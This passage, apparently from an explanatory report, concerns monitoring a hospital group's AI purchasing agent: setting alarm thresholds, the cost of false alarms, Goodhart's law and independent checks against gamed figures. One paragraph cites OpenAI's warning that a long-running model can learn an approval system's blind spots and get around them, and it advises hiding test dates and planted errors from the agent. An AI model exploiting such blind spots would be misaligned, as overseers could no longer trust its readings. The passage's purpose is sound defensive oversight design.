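The group should set its threshold and planned responses before it sees any readings, but it may later find that it chose the threshold badly. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor conservative and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Such changes are reasonable if someone tests them first. Before loosening an alarm, the group could apply the new setting to its old readings and planted errors to see which real problems it would have missed. It should record the reason for the change and apply the new threshold only to later readings, so that a manager can't use it to cancel an alarm that has already sounded.

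### The cost of checking

A false alarm can itself do harm. At the rates in the earlier example, each working day without the agent leaves 240 orders unplaced. If all 1,000 deployments were groups like the one in that example, and each withdrew its agent for ten working days after a first alarm, the 49.5 false alarms would delay about 119,000 orders, or almost 15,000 for each harmful path the check found.

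An organisation may also improve a reading without fixing the problem behind it. Under what economists call Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Suppose the hospital group pays its purchasing manager a bonus for raising the effective number of suppliers above 2.4. The manager has the agent split the saline orders equally among five brands, and the number rises to 5. But two factories make all five brands, so the effective number of factories is at most 2.

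The agent might find such shortcuts too, if its instructions reward a good reading. OpenAI warns that a model working over long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots and use them to get around it. This is another reason to keep the test dates and the list of planted errors where the agent can't read them.

A measure can stay useful even when people work to improve their score on it. OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests and reports that improving on those tests made the model behave more safely in real use. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible when a test closely resembles the real task. For example, buyers who practise for a withdrawal test by placing orders without the agent improve the skill the group wants them to have.

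To tell real improvement from gaming, the group needs a second measure that nobody has a reason to game. It could ask a randomly chosen backup supplier for an urgent delivery, or send someone to count the boxes of one product in one storeroom. If the official stock figure rises from 8 days' supply to 20 but the hand counts find only 12, most of the reported improvement isn't real. The group could change the second measure every few months so that nobody learns to game it. It should keep the main indicators the same so that it has a baseline for detecting slow change.
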